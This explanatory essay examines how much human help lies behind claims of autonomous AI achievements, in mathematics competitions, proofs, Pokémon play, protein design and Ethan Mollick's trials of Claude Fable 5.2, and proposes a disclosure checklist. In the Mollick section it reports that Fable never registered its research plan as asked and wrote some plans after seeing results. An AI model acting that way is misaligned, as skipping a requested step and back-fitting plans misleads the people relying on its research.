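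According to *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, OpenAI's staff told the model in one prompt on problem 6 to "Try using a BSS barrier type argument". This is a known technique for choosing items one at a time while keeping certain quantities within a moving limit. Anthropic said that such a specific hint greatly narrows the search.

How much the hint reduces the model's credit depends on where the technique came from. OpenAI's staff supplied the strategy if they thought of the technique themselves, but only a judgement about which of the model's ideas to pursue if the model had already tried it and they told it to persist. A reader would need the earlier transcripts to tell. The hint may not have been essential, either. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that researchers at the company Cursor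 got a solution to the same problem from an AI working autonomously, and that experts consider the solution correct.

Other entrants besides OpenAI also used human help. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that several submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations between people and models, although the rules barred mathematical input from people. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

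Google DeepMind's entry involved much less human help. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team pasted the problems unchanged into Aletheia, a mathematics system built on Gemini. A second prompt, written in advance, then had Gemini check each answer and write it up. Nobody commented on a proof or asked for more detail.

Even so, they found the word "autonomous" unclear in two ways. They wondered whether a proof still counts if a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a step, since only an expert would know which step to ask about. The rules also seemed to let experts choose the best of many attempts, which could be a huge advantage.

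They made limited use of this second freedom by running two versions of Aletheia and choosing the better answer to each problem. Together the two versions solved six problems, according to the majority opinion of the experts. Separately, one solved four and the other five, so choosing between their answers added one or two problems. Neither version answered the other four problems, which saved the experts from reading wrong proofs.

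The organisers ran the systems themselves in the next round, in June. They gave each of four systems ten new problems and up to 24 hours, with no further contact. The referees did not know which system had written which proof, and the organisers published the logs and costs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) rates the autonomy of the February entries as "not verified" and of the June entries as "near-guaranteed". Seven of the ten June problems got at least one passing solution.

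Those controls could not exclude help from before the test. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Several solutions copied the author's terms and even the labels, without citing the paper. The central idea was the author's, though finding the right proof to adapt is a skill that mathematicians use all the time. First Proof also tests only the last stage of research, after people have chosen the questions and developed the concepts needed to state them.

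### Levels of autonomy

Feng, Trinh and colleagues proposed a standard way to label such results, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. Their scale for autonomy has three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | People did the core mathematics, and AI made minor contributions | A paper on game theory and machine learning in which Aletheia improved one bound |
| C | People and AI both made essential contributions | A paper on networks for which Aletheia outlined a strategy and people worked out the proofs |
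| A | AI did the core mathematics without essential human intervention | A paper that calculates "eigenweights", a set of constants in geometry |

A separate scale for significance runs from 0, for an exercise, to 4, for a landmark of a generation. In early 2026, the team rated none of its own results above level 2, which is for an ordinary publishable paper. Rating significance separately is useful because an AI can solve a trivial problem alone or make a small contribution to an important one.

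The eigenweights paper is rated A2. Its "human-AI interaction card", a short log that the team wants such papers to include, lists three human steps. People asked Aletheia for the constants for one family of cases, and after it solved that, they asked for a second family and then a third. They also wrote the final paper, because they believe that only a person can be accountable for its contents.

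Level A therefore doesn't mean that people did nothing, but readers can easily miss this. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits Aletheia with the entire research process, including "problem understanding and theory construction", but the problem came from earlier work by three mathematicians, who had calculated some of the constants themselves.

The boundary between levels is also uncertain when one side only inspires the other. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, Feng and colleagues rate the result H, even if it would not have happened without the AI. By the same reasoning, a result would be rated A if a mathematician's remark led the AI to the key idea. A hint like the one on problem 6 would then not lower the AI's rating, which seems far too generous.

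A level also describes one success and leaves out the failures around it. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Aletheia gave 212 answers. Of the 200 that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong, 137 were wrong and 50 were correct only for a version of the question that Erdős had not intended. The other 13 answered the intended question, but nine of those problems already had published solutions. The remaining four answers are rated level A, although they became usable results only after people had sorted through all 212.

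Other researchers use the same words differently. On the scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), even the highest degree of autonomy involves a researcher who brings the idea, outlines a plan and steers the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 AI systems for scientific research and found that 21 had at least one point where people could step in. It separately marks the levels of autonomy that developers claimed without an outside check.

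People also have reasons to exaggerate the AI's role. AI companies want their models to look capable, and Feng and colleagues warn that mathematicians may overstate AI's part in their own work because doing so brings them more attention.

A plain description of what people did is often more useful than a level of autonomy. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives one for Aria, a system that proved 4,257 statements about software in about 16 days. People did nothing except start the run. Nobody looked at a goal, wrote a step of a proof or restarted the program. This shows that Aria had no human help during the run, but not what the underlying model had read beforehand.

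### The minimum spanning tree paper

A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using the smallest possible total of some quantity, such as the length of cable needed to reach every house in a village. Since 1995, computer scientists have known a method that takes time proportional to the number of links if it can make random choices. The best time proven without randomness, by Bernard Chazelle in 2000, was very slightly longer. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a method that takes time proportional to the number of links without random choices.

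The researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their account that month in a blog post titled "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".

This is clearest for the checking, which the three authors did. Simplifying and clarifying a proof also does more than improve its style, since other experts can only trust a proof they can follow. On DeepMind's scale, the result would be level A, and probably higher than level 2 for significance.

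Readers can't tell from the statement who chose the problem. This matters less than usual because the problem was famous and choosing it took no special insight. A person who picks an obscure problem because it looks solvable contributes much more.

The amount of human steering is the least certain part. "Minimal" intervention could mean one request to continue or an expert's decision to drop a bad approach after a day. Even "try again" can be a cue if it comes from someone who can recognise a mistake, as it was for Kambhampati's re-prompted models. Either the full prompts or the number of failed attempts would settle this.

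Other papers on spanning trees from the same month show how widely such statements vary. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says that its authors developed ideas in discussions with ChatGPT and verified them. The model may have had the ideas and people approved them, or the reverse, so the paper could belong at any of the three levels. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) discloses that two models checked the results and helped write the text. AI helped only with the writing of *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026).

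As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, a computer-checked proof establishes that a result is correct, but novelty and human contribution need separate evidence.

The date when someone chose a problem can also matter. Willison describes a dispute from September 2026 involving two researchers who had worked on a problem for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, and made a breakthrough in August. They then heard that a team at OpenAI was working on a related problem with a similar approach. They asked when the team had sent its first prompt, and eventually learned that it was within the past few days. That doesn't prove that the team used their work. But a rumour that a problem has been solved is valuable, because others can infer from it that the problem is solvable and worth a large computing bill.

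### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

A game leaves a fuller record than a proof, because viewers can watch every move. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game from the 1990s. Claude got stuck in one cave for days and never finished the game. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game. An independent engineer known as Joel Z had built Gemini's harness, the software that connected it to the game.

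It was tempting to conclude that Gemini was the better player, but the two harnesses supplied different things:

| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Screenshots and some facts from the game's memory | The same, with much more of the screen translated into text |
| Map | No lasting map of explored areas | A text map of explored areas that marked where the player could walk |
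| Notes | A file that Claude wrote and edited | Regular summaries of progress and goals |
| Helpers | A tool that walked to a chosen spot on the screen | Extra copies of Gemini with prompts for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles |

The map was probably the most valuable item, since much of the game is finding a way through caves and buildings. Joel Z himself asked viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and information.

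According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, Joel Z took away all the screenshots for a while, and Gemini played about as well as before. Most of its success therefore did not depend on seeing the game. A program had already turned the picture into text, and the model struggled to use the raw picture.

The helpers are a mixed case. They were copies of Gemini, so Gemini solved the boulder puzzles itself, but a person had noticed that these puzzles needed special attention and written several paragraphs explaining them.

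Joel Z also changed the harness during the first run, which took 813 hours. A second run with the finished harness took about half as long. No one intervened during that run, but the harness was based partly on what Joel Z had learned from watching the first.

### Results from several systems at once

In other cases, several AI systems share the work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) announced a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The title credits one model, but physicists chose the question and calculated the simplest cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified their expressions and guessed a general formula. An internal OpenAI model proved the formula after about 12 hours, and the physicists verified it. Because these stages are separate, a reader can credit each one to whoever did it.

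Credit for OpenAI's protein designs is harder to divide. In November 2026, the company reported in "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five intended targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News. But specialised biology models helped supply the sequences (the chains of building blocks that make up a protein) and choose which candidates to test.

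Filtering candidates before they are tested can greatly change the success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that two of GPT-6.2's 100 designs would bind. If a specialised model discards 80 that wouldn't, the laboratory will find that two of the remaining 20 bind. The increase from 2% to 10% is due entirely to the filter.

So the 11% measures what GPT-6.2 and the specialised models can do together. Specialised models usually do this kind of design without a general-purpose model, so a trivial program that forwarded the target to one of them might also have found some binders. By that test, they count as outside help, at least where they supplied sequences. To find GPT-6.2's share, a laboratory could test proteins from the specialised models alone, a random sample of GPT-6.2's own sequences, and proteins from the combination. The result is still valuable to anyone who needs a protein,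 whichever model produced it.

### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Informal trials by users have even fewer controls, but they can cover very different kinds of work. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a series of unrelated tasks, including these:

| Task | What Mollick contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make something impressive to show readers | One prompt | A video that he compared to the work of a human expert |
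| Turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console | One prompt | Six working games |
| Launch a business | One prompt, but he stopped it before it opened | A plausible plan and sample issues of a newsletter |
| Recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | A prompt and several rounds of criticism | A website on 35 works |
| Do original research on entrepreneurship | Less than an hour of his time, plus reviews by GPT-6 Pro | A 182-page paper, not yet publishable |

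Mollick took AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He judged that the model "almost" met this standard and called it "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people at some parts of many tasks.

The keyboard is the best evidence of the five. Mollick knew of no public instructions for it, so Fable had to read the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the lights, knob and joystick. Anthropic is very unlikely to have prepared Fable for this task, and nobody helped after the first prompt, so the trial comes close to testing whether the machine can solve a new problem unaided. The five examples together also provide some variety.

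Fable did the later tasks less independently. Its first version of the Auden course was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game. Fable detected neither problem, so Mollick had to judge the quality himself. For the research paper, GPT-6 Pro, a model from a different company, twice identified faults that needed fixing. Mollick reported all this, so readers can tell which results were unaided.

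The trials can't show how often Fable succeeds, because Mollick made one attempt at most tasks and chose which tasks to try. The request for something impressive let the model pick its strongest subject. Mollick also wrote the prompts and judged the results knowing that an AI had produced them. No human expert did the same tasks for comparison. A good business plan is weak evidence that Fable could run the business.

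Judging the work was difficult even for an expert. Mollick asked Fable to register its research plan publicly before the analysis, but it never did, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. Nobody, including Mollick, has fully checked the paper.

### What to disclose

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states its prediction about AI in mathematics with deliberate gaps. Some tools will succeed at some tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some supervision and at some success rate. Anyone who reports an "unaided" result should fill in those gaps. The cases above suggest that a report should disclose:

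1. who chose the problem, when, and who put it into the form that the system received;
2. every later prompt in full, including "try again", and whether its writer could judge the answer;
3. what the harness supplied, on which problems people developed it, and how the system did without it;
4. which other AI systems contributed, and what they can do alone;
5. how many attempts and versions of the system there were, and who chose among them;
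6. how many other problems the system tried, including the failures;
7. how much time and money the work took;
8. who checked the result, what they corrected and whether they had a stake in it;
9. which earlier work the result resembles, and whether the system could have read it.

A complete log of the successful run covers the second item and much of the third. It can't cover the fifth or sixth, because those depend on failures in other runs, which the developer may never publish. Outsiders can be sure of the figures for those two items only if someone independent runs the system, as the First Proof organisers did in June, or if the developer lists the problems publicly before starting.
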